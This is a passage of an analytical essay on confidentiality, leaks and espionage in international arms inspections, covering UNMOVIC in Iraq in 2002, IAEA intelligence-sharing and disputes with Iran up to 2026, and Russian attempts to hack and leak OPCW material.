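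However, the plan allowed inspectors to ask intelligence services for clarification and to tell them what would be useful. If a service reports suspicious work at a factory and UNMOVIC asks whether it means the old workshop or the new one behind it, the service learns from the question that there is a new workshop. This gap was probably unavoidable, since inspectors could not have used many of the tips without asking questions.

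UNMOVIC's own technical division was to install and maintain its equipment, to prevent a repeat of the antennas. The panel had also recommended that the inspectors buy monitoring technology independently. UNMOVIC got a unit to interpret aerial photographs, a job UNSCOM had largely left to governments. A small UN office would still have struggled to find an extra circuit that a skilled intelligence service had built into a camera.

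The reform of oversight was weaker. The panel had suggested a commission that could consider Iraq's complaints about inspections. The Security Council created a College of Commissioners to advise Blix, but did not list complaints among its tasks. Some Council members also pressed Blix to keep experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC to placate Iraq, according to de Messieres, who wrote up a discussion at the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Blix resisted, since people who knew too little about weapons to be useful spies would also have been poor inspectors.

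These rules did not restrain the Security Council, because UNMOVIC was its subsidiary and took orders from it. Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years, so they did not begin work there until 27 November 2002. Less than two weeks later, the United States demanded Iraq's weapons declaration, the most important document the inspectors had.

### Four days in December

On 8 November 2002, in Resolution 1441, the Security Council gave Iraq a month to submit a full declaration of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. On Friday 6 December, the Council made UNMOVIC the depositary of the declaration and asked it and the IAEA to look first for information that was sensitive or could help weapons to spread, according to the United Nations' *December 6 Press Statement by Security Council President* (2002). All fifteen members would wait seven to ten days for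 this screening. That evening, Secretary of State Colin Powell and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice decided that they did not want to wait, Preston reported in the *New York Times* (*US Is First to Get a Copy of*, 2002).

On Saturday morning John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, telephoned Alfonso Valdivieso of Colombia, who held the Council's presidency that month. Valdivieso recalled being told that the five permanent members "wanted to make some changes to the previous understanding", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Gets First Look at Report* (2002). The IAEA (2002) announced that Iraq had handed over the declaration at a Baghdad hotel at 8 p.m. that day. That was noon in New York, so Negroponte apparently called before the inspectors had received any of it.

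The declaration had 11,807 pages, plus 352 pages of supplements and a stack of computer disks. A UN official carried it through Cyprus to Vienna, where the IAEA's Jacques Baute collected the nuclear part on Sunday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. The rest reached New York at 8:40 that evening, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002). Powell had spent much of the weekend phoning other governments. At 11:30 p.m., Valdivieso decided to let the Americans take the Council's only copy. It left the building at about midnight, according to El Vaquero's *Iraq Accuses U.S. of Taking Over Document* (2002).

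The United Nations' official announcement, *Press Statement on Iraq by Security Council President* (2002), described the recipients as members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation" and did not mention the United States. American scientists and intelligence analysts began studying the declaration on Monday while colleagues were still copying it. Britain and France received their copies that day, and Russia and China received theirs on Tuesday, according to Rizvi's *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report* (2002). UNMOVIC's experts in New York had also started work, so they evidently had access to their own set.

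A UN official told the Los Angeles Times that several Council members, including the United States, had pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, for copies of the nuclear section. The official said ElBaradei had resisted because he feared a leak would teach other countries how to build a bomb. But the table of contents that the Americans published on Monday included uranium enrichment, which suggests that the Council's copy contained the nuclear section too.

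Colombia had reasons to oblige Washington. Powell had returned from a visit there on Wednesday, after announcing large increases in American military aid. Colombia depended on American helicopters and money, and would have thought carefully before refusing him a favour the same week. A Colombian diplomat told Preston that his government had made a "political decision" to go along with the United States. The aid cannot have been a reward for reversing Friday's agreement, because Powell announced it before the Council reached that agreement.

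Iraq called the handover "unprecedented extortion" and accused the Americans of possibly forging parts of the text. Forgery would have been risky, since Iraq knew what it had written and the IAEA had collected the nuclear section in Vienna. Iraq's foreign minister had warned the Council only against publishing the technical details, because they could help others make weapons, and Iraq had not asked for the declaration to be kept from Washington.

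### Why five members could read it and ten could not

American officials gave several reasons for the change. Negroponte called the copying a service to other countries, and his government argued that UN copying was too slow and not secure. The more serious argument was that weapon designs should not reach states without such weapons. All ten elected members had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, which legally restricted their access to such data. The five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and, as one official told Preston, had "nothing to gain in terms of proliferation" from an uncensored text. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, also said the only purpose was to protect the treaties.

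The danger was real, since Blix told a reporter that the declaration contained some "cookbooks" for weapons, according to Scoop's *Initial analysis of Iraqi declaration next week* (2002). But this is an argument for giving the ten members an edited text, which Friday's plan would already have done. Under that plan, only the inspectors would have read the full version before the screening, and there would have been fewer copies to steal. The argument is also weaker for the chemical sections, because the CWC bans chemical weapons for the United States and China as well as Norway.

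Washington therefore also needed to argue that the five could help with the screening. Blix accepted this and asked them to advise him by Friday 13 December on what to cut. He doubted that Russia and China could comment in detail by then, because their copies still had to reach Moscow and Beijing. More urgently, the Americans wanted to compare the document with their own intelligence and look for omissions that would put Iraq in violation of the Council's demands.

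The elected members objected mainly to being treated unequally. Ole Peter Kolby of Norway said that "all members should have the same access to information", because all of them had to judge whether Iraq was complying. Mikhail Wehbe, the Syrian ambassador, said the decision contradicted "every kind of logic" by which the Council worked. Mexico had wanted everyone to receive the same version at the same time, but gave in after Powell telephoned its foreign minister. Hans von Sponeck, who had run the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq, told Rizvi that the arrangement reinforced a "caste system" in the Council.

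Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said on Monday that he would not quibble with the Council's decision, but by Wednesday he was calling it "unfortunate", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). Blix had no complaint, saying, "We work at the service of the Security Council."

He was legally right. The disclosure was permitted because the Council had demanded the declaration and could decide who read it. But under the CWC every member is entitled to see the others' declarations, while here a country's rank decided which version it saw. Apart from the veto, Norway and Syria had the same vote as Britain on Iraq's compliance, but they had to base it on evidence that Britain had helped to select.

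### The edited version

Diplomats from the ten elected members collected their copies of the edited Iraqi declaration from UNMOVIC's offices on 17 December. The papers came in sealed, unmarked envelopes about ten centimetres thick, according to China Daily's *Edited version of Iraqi arms declaration being given entire security council* (2002). Dawn reported that UNMOVIC supplied about 3,500 pages on chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA about 2,000 on the nuclear programme.

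Cusick and Arbuthnot (2002), in *Bush Administration Tore 8,000 Pages*, claimed that the United States had cut more than 8,000 pages before the Security Council's ten elected members could see them. They were almost certainly wrong about who made the cuts. UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002) attributes the cuts to UNMOVIC and the IAEA, as did the heads of both agencies. The 8,000 figure seems to come from subtracting 3,500 from 11,807, which gives 8,307. With the IAEA's pages included, the gap was about 6,300.

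Most of the missing pages were probably not secret. Blix had promised a working version only of the declaration's "main part", which he put at about 3,000 pages, so the rest were presumably annexes and supporting papers that nobody had yet screened. The numbers are easier to compare for the nuclear section, which lost between 100 and 400 pages, depending on which press report of its original length is correct. ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had removed information on weapons technology, on Iraq's attempts to develop it, and on where to buy sensitive equipment. He described the editing as minimal in a briefing reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002).

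The elected members still had a legitimate complaint. One diplomat told reporters that the edited text had no summary and no statement by Iraq that it had no weapons programme. The original came with an 80-page summary, according to Linzer (2002) of the Associated Press. Iraq's denial contained no instructions for making weapons, and leaving it out made Iraq look more evasive than it had been. The same diplomat said that the many gaps seemed to have been made by UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the permanent members, "not by Iraq".

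Wehbe had told BBC News that he feared the big powers would declare Iraq in "material breach" of Resolution 1441 before the elected members had even seen the declaration. The elected members received it two days before Blix briefed the Council on 19 December. Blix said that the declaration contained little new evidence about weapons, and noted that some members had had the text for only a day. Hours later, Powell announced that its omissions amounted to "another material breach". Valdivieso's statement that day, the United Nations' *Statement to Press on Iraq Inspections by Security Council President* (2002), said that members still had to finish their analysis and would discuss the declaration again in January.

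Powell's judgement did not depend on the edited version, and Blix agreed that Iraq had failed to answer old questions. But Blix also said that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no weapons. Elected members could not check the full text to decide between these two readings.

### The suppliers' names

UNMOVIC had spent several days blacking out the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Blix cited UNSCOM's earlier concern that companies would stop helping inspectors who exposed them. He added that some had exported their goods legally, without knowing how Iraq would use them. Many of the companies were from the permanent members' own countries, which gave those governments another reason to keep the names secret.

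The secret lasted ten days, until the Berlin newspaper *die tageszeitung* reported on 17 December that it had part of the original declaration, with a list of suppliers. More than half of the suppliers, 80 companies, were German, and 24 were American (Hooper and Goldenberg 2002, *Germany Was "Key Supplier" of Saddam Supplier*). The newspaper named Siemens, Daimler-Benz, Hewlett-Packard and Honeywell, among others. British officials thought the list seemed accurate, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. Democracy Now! (2002) reported that the journalist, Andreas Zumach, had obtained several hundred unedited pages. UNMOVIC had also censored the declaration hastily, and readers of the missile section could still make out some West German and Swiss names under the ink.

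Nobody has identified the leaker, but the article's date rules out most of the governments that the permanent members had considered too risky. It appeared before the ten elected members collected their copies, which omitted the names. Of those ten, only Colombia might have seen the full text earlier, because one diplomat expected it to receive a copy as president of the Security Council. If Colombia was not the source, the leak must have come from Iraq, a permanent member, or somebody at UNMOVIC or the IAEA.

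UN diplomats suspected the United States of leaking the pages to embarrass Germany, which opposed the war. But according to Democracy Now! (2002), the pages also implicated four American government departments and three nuclear weapons laboratories. That makes an American leak less likely. Iraq had a better motive, since the list showed that its accusers had helped to arm it. If Iraq leaked the pages, nobody breached confidentiality, because a state may publish its own declaration.

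The declaration also undid much of the protection that Ekeus had given these companies, because Washington now had Iraq's list. Diplomats presumed that the permanent members already knew the names, but the companies had relied on a promise from the inspectors that Iraq had never made.

### Two photographs

In February 2004 Blix told the *Guardian*, in an interview that ZNetwork republished, that he suspected the United States had bugged his office and his home in New York before the war. He admitted he had no conclusive evidence. He had repeated trouble with his home telephone, but thought the cause might have been "something trivial". UN security staff had searched both places for listening devices, but he did not say they had found any. He held sensitive conversations in restaurants or in the street.

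Blix's best evidence was a visit from John Wolf, the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, about two weeks before the invasion. Wolf showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb but refused to explain how he had got them. Blix was convinced that the photographs could only have come from inside UNMOVIC. He thought that somebody might have broken into the secure fax, or that one of his employees might have handed them over, though he considered the second explanation unlikely.

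If Blix was right about where the photographs came from, UNMOVIC lost control of confidential material. The photographs are much weaker evidence of bugging, because a microphone cannot pick up a photograph. An employee may have passed them on, which would have been a breach of confidentiality, or someone may have tapped the fax, which would have been covert collection. The account depends on Blix alone, and the interview includes no response from Wolf.

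Australia's public broadcaster quoted an intelligence official as saying that agencies routinely monitored Blix's mobile phone in Iraq and shared the transcripts among the United States, Britain and Australia. Blix doubted this because he had not used his mobile there. He thought agencies were more likely to have listened to him in New York while the Council was preparing to vote. This was plausible. Clare Short, a former British minister, had just claimed that American and British intelligence had bugged Annan's office, and Butler said it was "plainly silly" to think that nobody had listened to his calls when he ran UNSCOM.

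Blix protected the information he considered most sensitive, the time and place of surprise inspections. Staff carried those instructions by hand and never discussed them by telephone. He pointed out that only Iraq could have used that information. Washington could use his conversations mainly to learn what he thought and how he would report it, which mattered a great deal to governments seeking votes for a war.

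### Whether the staff rules held

No evidence has emerged that an UNMOVIC inspector worked secretly for a government, or of anything comparable to UNSCOM's scanners or antennas. But the inspections lasted less than four months. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that supplies journalists with experts, Blix said in November 2002 that he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any he found to leave. The institute also quoted Susan Wright, a historian of biological weapons, who said the United States had 30 inspectors on UNMOVIC's roster, more than any other country. She warned that if Iraq suspected espionage, it would have to either expose its defences or resist, and resisting could give the United States a reason to attack.

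Robert Kelley, who was deputy head for analysis on the IAEA's Iraq team, later described how little the recruitment of experts had changed. His SIPRI paper *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* says that a very large share of the new UN inspectors in 2002 came from the American military and nuclear weapons laboratories and had access to classified American intelligence. UNMOVIC's plan did not govern the IAEA, and Kelley does not separate the two bodies' staff. If his description fits UNMOVIC too, some of its inspectors had a relationship with Washington that bypassed the single official who was supposed to receive intelligence, though that would not prove that they sent Washington anything in return.

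The American government may not have wanted much from the inspectors. Kelley wrote that it generally ignored the findings they passed to it through the UN. A contact at the American mission in Vienna advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". In the 1990s the United States had needed inspectors to find out what Iraq was hiding, but by early 2003 they were reporting that they could not find it. The one-way rule was therefore never tested as severely as UNSCOM's promises had been.

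Iraq did not stop cooperating. Inspectors entered a presidential site after a minor delay, and the Iraqi complaints that Blix passed on to the Council in December concerned the choice of that site and visits on the Muslim day of rest. He mentioned no complaint about spying. This was a great improvement on 1998, but it is weak evidence that Iraq trusted the new rules, because Iraq was trying to avert an invasion and could not risk turning the inspectors away.

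## Nuclear inspectors, shared intelligence and Iran, 1991 to 2026

The IAEA's secrecy rules are older than the OPCW's, and stricter because members generally may not see one another's declarations. An early IAEA document on safeguards, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets staff reveal a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has cleared to hear it.

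Iran's agreement with the IAEA contains the same ban, with an exception. Iran quoted the text in a letter of complaint, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The exception lets staff give "specific information" about inspections to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments that includes the United States, but only as far as the agency's work requires. Iran can keep its most sensitive designs at home and make inspectors read them there. Staff who leave the IAEA promise never to pass on what they learned, whereas the OPCW's secrecy agreement has a five-year limit. In 1997 the Board endorsed a confidentiality regime under which a state can ask for a document to be classified, and nobody may declassify it without that state's consent.

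### Tips from intelligence agencies

Until 1991 inspectors checked nuclear plants one at a time. They looked for undeclared work inside the plants they knew about, but not for secret material elsewhere in the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. After the Gulf War they discovered how much Iraq had hidden. Inspectors who have only a list of declared plants have little chance of finding an undeclared one, and the IAEA had no satellites or spies of its own.

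In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told its Board that it was using information that governments had collected through "national means", the diplomatic phrase for spying and satellites. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how this works. A government or organisation volunteers information about another state, such as an attempt to buy restricted equipment or signs of a hidden plant. Specialists judge whether the information is technically plausible and compare it with the state's declarations, inspection results, trade data and commercial satellite pictures. If it still looks relevant, the agency first asks the state concerned about it. The IAEA has found some of the tips accurate and others "lacking in credibility".

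The IAEA keeps this material on a separate computer system, and only staff who need it for their duties may see it. The Board hears how the agency uses the material, but members have no general right to read the original tip. Like UNMOVIC, the agency is supposed to receive intelligence without giving any in return.

The IAEA receives little such material. In 2014 it was receiving around 700,000 entries a year in states' nuclear accounts, compared with about 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, described outside information as "central to the IAEA's work". Most of that information was public, but a good tip about a secret plant can be more useful to inspectors than thousands of correct entries about a known plant.

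Intelligence also made inspections more effective. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, while the strongest version of the newer system had no known major failures. That version combines intelligence tips with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The record is encouraging but not conclusive, because few countries are known to have tried to cheat under it.

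Russia's representative, Berdennikov (2014), complained in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* that decisions about inspections had once rested on "good technical sense and science", and that the situation had become more complicated now that the agency wanted to use information from third parties. Using such information raises a problem of fairness, because a government that supplies a tip usually wants to hide how it got it, so the accused state may not see enough of the evidence to rebut it. However, a tip can also lead inspectors to ask questions they might otherwise never have asked.

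Both problems came up in 2020, when the IAEA wanted to visit two places in Iran. Iran replied that papers based on the intelligence services' "fabricated information" did not oblige it to open anything, according to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal. The Board then called on Iran to provide access, in its first vote on a safeguards resolution in almost ten years. Iran let the inspectors in that summer, and the IAEA later reported that samples from both places contained man-made uranium particles that needed explaining. Iran was therefore wrong to dismiss the request, wherever the papers came from.

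### The case for a bank vault

The best evidence that confidentiality works comes from *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by the American political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019). They begin by asking why governments that catch another state cheating often say nothing. In 1978, for example, the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept it to themselves.

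In this theory, governments usually stay silent because evidence reveals how it was obtained. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States published spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles and won a great deal of support, but the CIA later concluded that the publicity had damaged its ability to collect intelligence. Governments can remove the revealing details before publishing, but then they are asking other countries to trust an interested party.

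An international body can offer a way out by acting, in Carnegie and Carson's phrase, as a "bank vault". It receives the evidence in private, checks it and publishes only its own conclusion. Their argument fits into a simple inequality. Let B be what a government gains from exposing a cheat, C the harm it suffers if its methods come out, and p the chance that they do. It will share the evidence if

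B > pC.

Publishing the evidence makes p, the chance of exposure, equal to 1. If the benefit B is 10 and the harm from exposure C is 100, the government will not publish, but it will tell an inspectorate whose chance of leaking is below 10%, provided that the inspectorate's verdict carries as much weight as the published evidence would have. The inspectorate's security therefore does not have to be perfect. In a draft chapter of Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, an official at an unnamed organisation admits that its members expect a few states known for hacking to get into some of its systems. The members kept using those systems because most other governments could not get in.

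To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence governments had given the IAEA, and analysed every known case of a country pursuing nuclear weapons. They also interviewed officials and used documents from the CIA, the IAEA and several archives, listed in their *Replication Data*. As the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Interviewees from several kinds of organisation said that leaks of sensitive information were rare.

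The increase in sharing is the more convincing of the two results, because the theory directly predicts it and governments have little other reason to trust an office that leaks. The fall in suspected facilities has more possible causes. During the 1990s the IAEA also began to analyse public sources systematically and gained wider access under Additional Protocols, and either change could have discouraged a government from building a secret plant. But more tips should have produced more suspicions, so the fall is impressive if the analysis separates these influences well.

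However, their study measures protection for the government that supplies intelligence, not for the country the intelligence describes. The introduction to Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, the book that grew out of the article, defines sensitive information as private information whose spread would harm "the discloser". According to a footnote in the draft, if Germany reveals a Chinese firm's profits, the information does not count as sensitive, because Germany loses nothing. By the same logic, an American disclosure about an Iranian laboratory would count as sensitive only if it exposed an American source, and the inequality does not include Iran's losses.

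The results would therefore be the same if the IAEA guarded the CIA's secrets perfectly and Iran's badly. The same employees and computers protect both, so good security habits probably benefit Iran as well. But the agency has a stronger incentive to protect American secrets, because Washington can stop sending tips if the agency exposes a source, while Iran has a legal duty to keep submitting declarations however badly the agency protects them. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a related imbalance, since governments with good intelligence can choose whose violations to report to the inspectors.

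Governments that give the IAEA intelligence can also leak it themselves, and the agency's confidentiality rules cannot stop them. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that was supposed to show Iranian work on nuclear weapons. Officials of "a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had provided it to strengthen the case for stopping that program. The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had seen the document. The Carnegie Endowment thought he was right, but warned that the agency's credibility would suffer if it handled outsiders' allegations carelessly.

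### Reports that reached the newspapers

Iran has complained about leaks from the IAEA since at least September 2005. In a letter that month, it protested that Western media always obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. It also asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities", twenty years before its own facilities were attacked.

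The part about the media is true, and the evidence is public. Arms Control Law's *The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014), a post on an American legal blog, said that a diplomat had handed over the full confidential report "in the interests of promoting transparency", and attached it. As recently as November 2026, Reuters described a confidential report on Iran on the day it came out.

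These are breaches, but IAEA staff may have had no part in most of them. The only culprit anyone has described was a member state's diplomat. In its 2021 letter Iran blamed GovAtom, the website where the agency posts reports for governments. Iran said the site had more than 1,000 users, including people who had left their diplomatic missions but kept active accounts. As with the OPCW's batches of declarations, a report that so many people can open is likely to leak even if most of them are careful.

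Iran also objected to how much detail the reports contained. Its agreement allows the agency to publish summarised information if the Board decides to and Iran consents. Iran said the agency was circulating reports that gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and described how plants were built and run, and that the Board was making reports public without Iran's consent. Iran's argument about publication is strong, since the agreement clearly requires its consent. Its argument about what the Board itself may read is weaker, because the Board has to judge whether Iran is complying and needs more than a list of buildings and a rounded total to do so.

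Iran also accused Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA Deputy Director General who had run the agency's inspections, of violating confidentiality. It said it had complained repeatedly, most recently in December 2020. It requested an investigation and asked whether former officials could still use GovAtom. But the letter does not identify anything secret that Heinonen revealed, so it establishes only that Iran made the accusation.

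In the letter, Iran asked the IAEA to give reports only to Board members, stamp them "confidential" and consider creating a commission like the OPCW's to settle disputes over confidentiality. The IAEA circulated the letter "for information" and did not answer it in the same document. The first two requests were modest. The third would have given Iran a place to complain, though the OPCW's commission can usually only make recommendations.

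Other critics thought the agency was already too secretive. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* quotes Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, as saying that its limited transparency was declining. The diplomat who leaked the 2013 report evidently agreed. Breaking a confidentiality rule to improve public debate can harm the inspected state as much as breaking it for money.

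### Scientists' names and damaged power lines

Iran's gravest charge against the IAEA is that it helped Iran's enemies find and kill Iranian scientists. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran's deputy ambassador told the UN Security Council there was strong suspicion that the killers had used information from UN bodies, including IAEA interviews with scientists. Iran pointed out that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors.

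The victim's meeting with inspectors shortly before his murder is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that anybody passed on his name. Senior people at Natanz would have met inspectors often. An assassin also needs the victim's home address and route to work, which inspectors had no reason to record.

In a 2007 resolution, the Security Council named and imposed sanctions on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, two scientists it linked to Iran's military research. It added in Fakhrizadeh's entry that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. Abbasi survived a bombing in 2010, and Fakhrizadeh was murdered in 2020, two years after Israel's prime minister named him on television. Nobody needed a secret IAEA file to identify either man, because the UN had published their names under its own rules. Iran's complaint about UN bodies was therefore partly right, even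 if no inspector ever leaked.

Abbasi made the next accusation himself in September 2012, by which time he was running Iran's atomic energy organisation. He told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs had blown up power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August. Inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the following morning. He suggested that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency, since whoever cut the power would want to know whether the centrifuges had survived. His evidence was the timing, which is suggestive, but surprise visits were a normal part of the inspectors' work and this one could easily have been a coincidence.

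In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked, Iranian media reported that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given scientists' names to Israel. The documents would be much better evidence than a coincidence if they were genuine and recorded where the names came from. But they were released by Iran's intelligence ministry, which was not impartial, and a name in an Israeli file would not by itself show who had supplied it. Israel had other sources, including an archive of Iran's past weapons work that its agents stole in 2018. *UN Watchdog Playing Blind Man's Bluff with Iran's Nuclear Program*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the archive confirmed the IAEA's suspicions that Iran had lied systematically.

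None of these accusations is proven, and the public evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence against the United States in Iraq, where officials confirmed the scanners and UNSCOM's chairman complained in writing. The lack of proof does not rule out that an inspector passed on a name, because Iran could not search the agency's records.

### Listening to the agency's head

The evidence that governments spied on the IAEA from outside is better. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, and Iranian diplomats. Its sources, American officials, said that the administration was looking for material to help remove him, but that the calls had not shown him doing anything improper. An IAEA spokesman replied that the agency had always assumed this sort of thing went on.

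The story that the United States listened to ElBaradei's calls is probably true, since it came from US officials. The collection was covert, and ElBaradei had not breached any promise to Iran. For Iran the effect was much the same as a breach, because anything its diplomats told him by telephone could reach Washington the same day. ElBaradei fared better than Bustani had at the OPCW, as the United States dropped its opposition and he won another term in 2005.

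In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran, too, had spied, collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents some years earlier. An inspected state that knows what the inspectors suspect can prepare its answers. The spying also weakens Iran's position as an injured party, though Iran may still reasonably object to others reading its secrets.

### The inspections stop

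Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (Xinhua, 2026).

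In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions, and Iran said the agreement could not continue as before. Iran formally ended it in November, after the agency's Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

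By November 2026 inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Iran had not told them what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but had never let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

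On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran had already told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack. It also declared a "firm commitment" to resuming its obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

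The dates suggest that the alleged leaks were not the main cause of this. Iran had complained about them for twenty years while continuing to admit inspectors. In January 2016 it began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, giving the agency more access, because the 2015 nuclear deal brought relief from sanctions. It stopped in February 2021 under a law that tied the decision to sanctions. Parliament had passed the law within days of Fakhrizadeh's murder, so anger over the killing may have contributed, but the law's main demand was economic.

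In 2025 the suspension followed the bombing within weeks. The return of sanctions then helped to wreck the first attempt at repair. The public explanations in November 2026 were mostly about military threats, although Iran also cited an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Inspections at Bushehr also suggest that Iran's main fear is not dishonest inspectors. If it were, Iran would have some reason to keep them out of there too, though a power station holds fewer secrets than an enrichment plant.

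Iran may also be hiding something. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would give the same explanations for refusing access to its uranium, so outsiders cannot determine Iran's motive from its ambassador's statements.

But the attacks made confidentiality far more important to Iran. An inspector at a bombed plant would see which machines had survived and whether the uranium was still in the tunnels. The IAEA needs those facts, but anyone planning another strike would also most want to know them. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which evidence of compliance cannot be separated from military secrets.

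Iran would still face this problem if every inspector were honest, nobody hacked the computers and GovAtom never leaked, because the Director General must tell the Board whether the uranium is there, and the United States has a seat on the Board. Iran's agreement allows it to insist that inspectors read its most sensitive plans on its own premises, but they would still have to report their conclusions. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has proposed "incremental steps" towards renewed access. Iran would have to decide at each step whether it could risk Washington learning the result.

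## Hacking, leaks and authorised sharing at the OPCW, 2013 to 2026

The OPCW began to hold a new kind of secret after Syria joined the CWC in 2013. Syria's government had agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avoid American and French air strikes, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. More attacks followed, and the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. The mission collected witness interviews, medical samples and the opinions of outside experts. This material would be of no use to a rival chemical company, but a government accused of the attacks, or defending the accused, would want to know what the investigators had and where they were unsure.

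The OPCW relied on secrecy to protect these investigations. Witnesses stayed anonymous for their own safety, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), an article on the Middle East website Al-Bab by a writer who rejects the theory that rebels staged the attacks. The OPCW also withheld the names of its experts so that outsiders could not interfere with them. It expected people to trust its scientists without seeing how they had reached their conclusions, but Russia, Syria's main ally, did not trust them.

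### The car park and the laboratory report

In April 2018 four Russian intelligence agents tried to hack into the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters. Somebody within range of a wireless network can try to record its traffic or imitate the network, capture employees' passwords as they log on, and then use them to enter the system. Hackers who use this method risk being caught because they have to be nearby. Dutch authorities caught the men, identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and expelled them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, later described their visit as a routine trip.

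Hackers can usually work from their own country without risk of arrest, so the GRU must have thought the OPCW's files were worth the risk of travelling. The OPCW had just finished testing the poison used in Salisbury, England, on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia. It was also about to send a team to Douma, near Damascus, where a suspected chemical attack had killed more than 40 people on 7 April. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, and Western governments blamed Syria for the one in Douma.

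As a member, Russia was already entitled to the formal reports, but it could get the material behind them, such as drafts, laboratory data and the names of witnesses, only by spying. There is no sign that the men in the car park got any of it. But Fernando Arias, the Spanish diplomat who became Director-General later that year, said it was not the first time somebody had targeted the OPCW, according to Al-Bab.

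The day after the incident, Lavrov read aloud from a confidential laboratory report prepared for the Salisbury investigation. He said the laboratory had found "traces" of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. He suggested that the Skripals had been poisoned with BZ rather than a Novichok, the type of nerve agent that Britain and the OPCW had identified. Russia's Sputnik News added that American, British and other NATO forces had used BZ, that neither Russia nor the Soviet Union had ever made it, and that the OPCW had left the discovery out of its own report.

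The laboratory did detect BZ. A few days later the OPCW explained that the chemical came from a control sample, which it had sent with the real samples to check the laboratory's work. Finding BZ in the control meant that the laboratory had passed. The OPCW had no reason to mention the BZ in a report on what had poisoned the Skripals.

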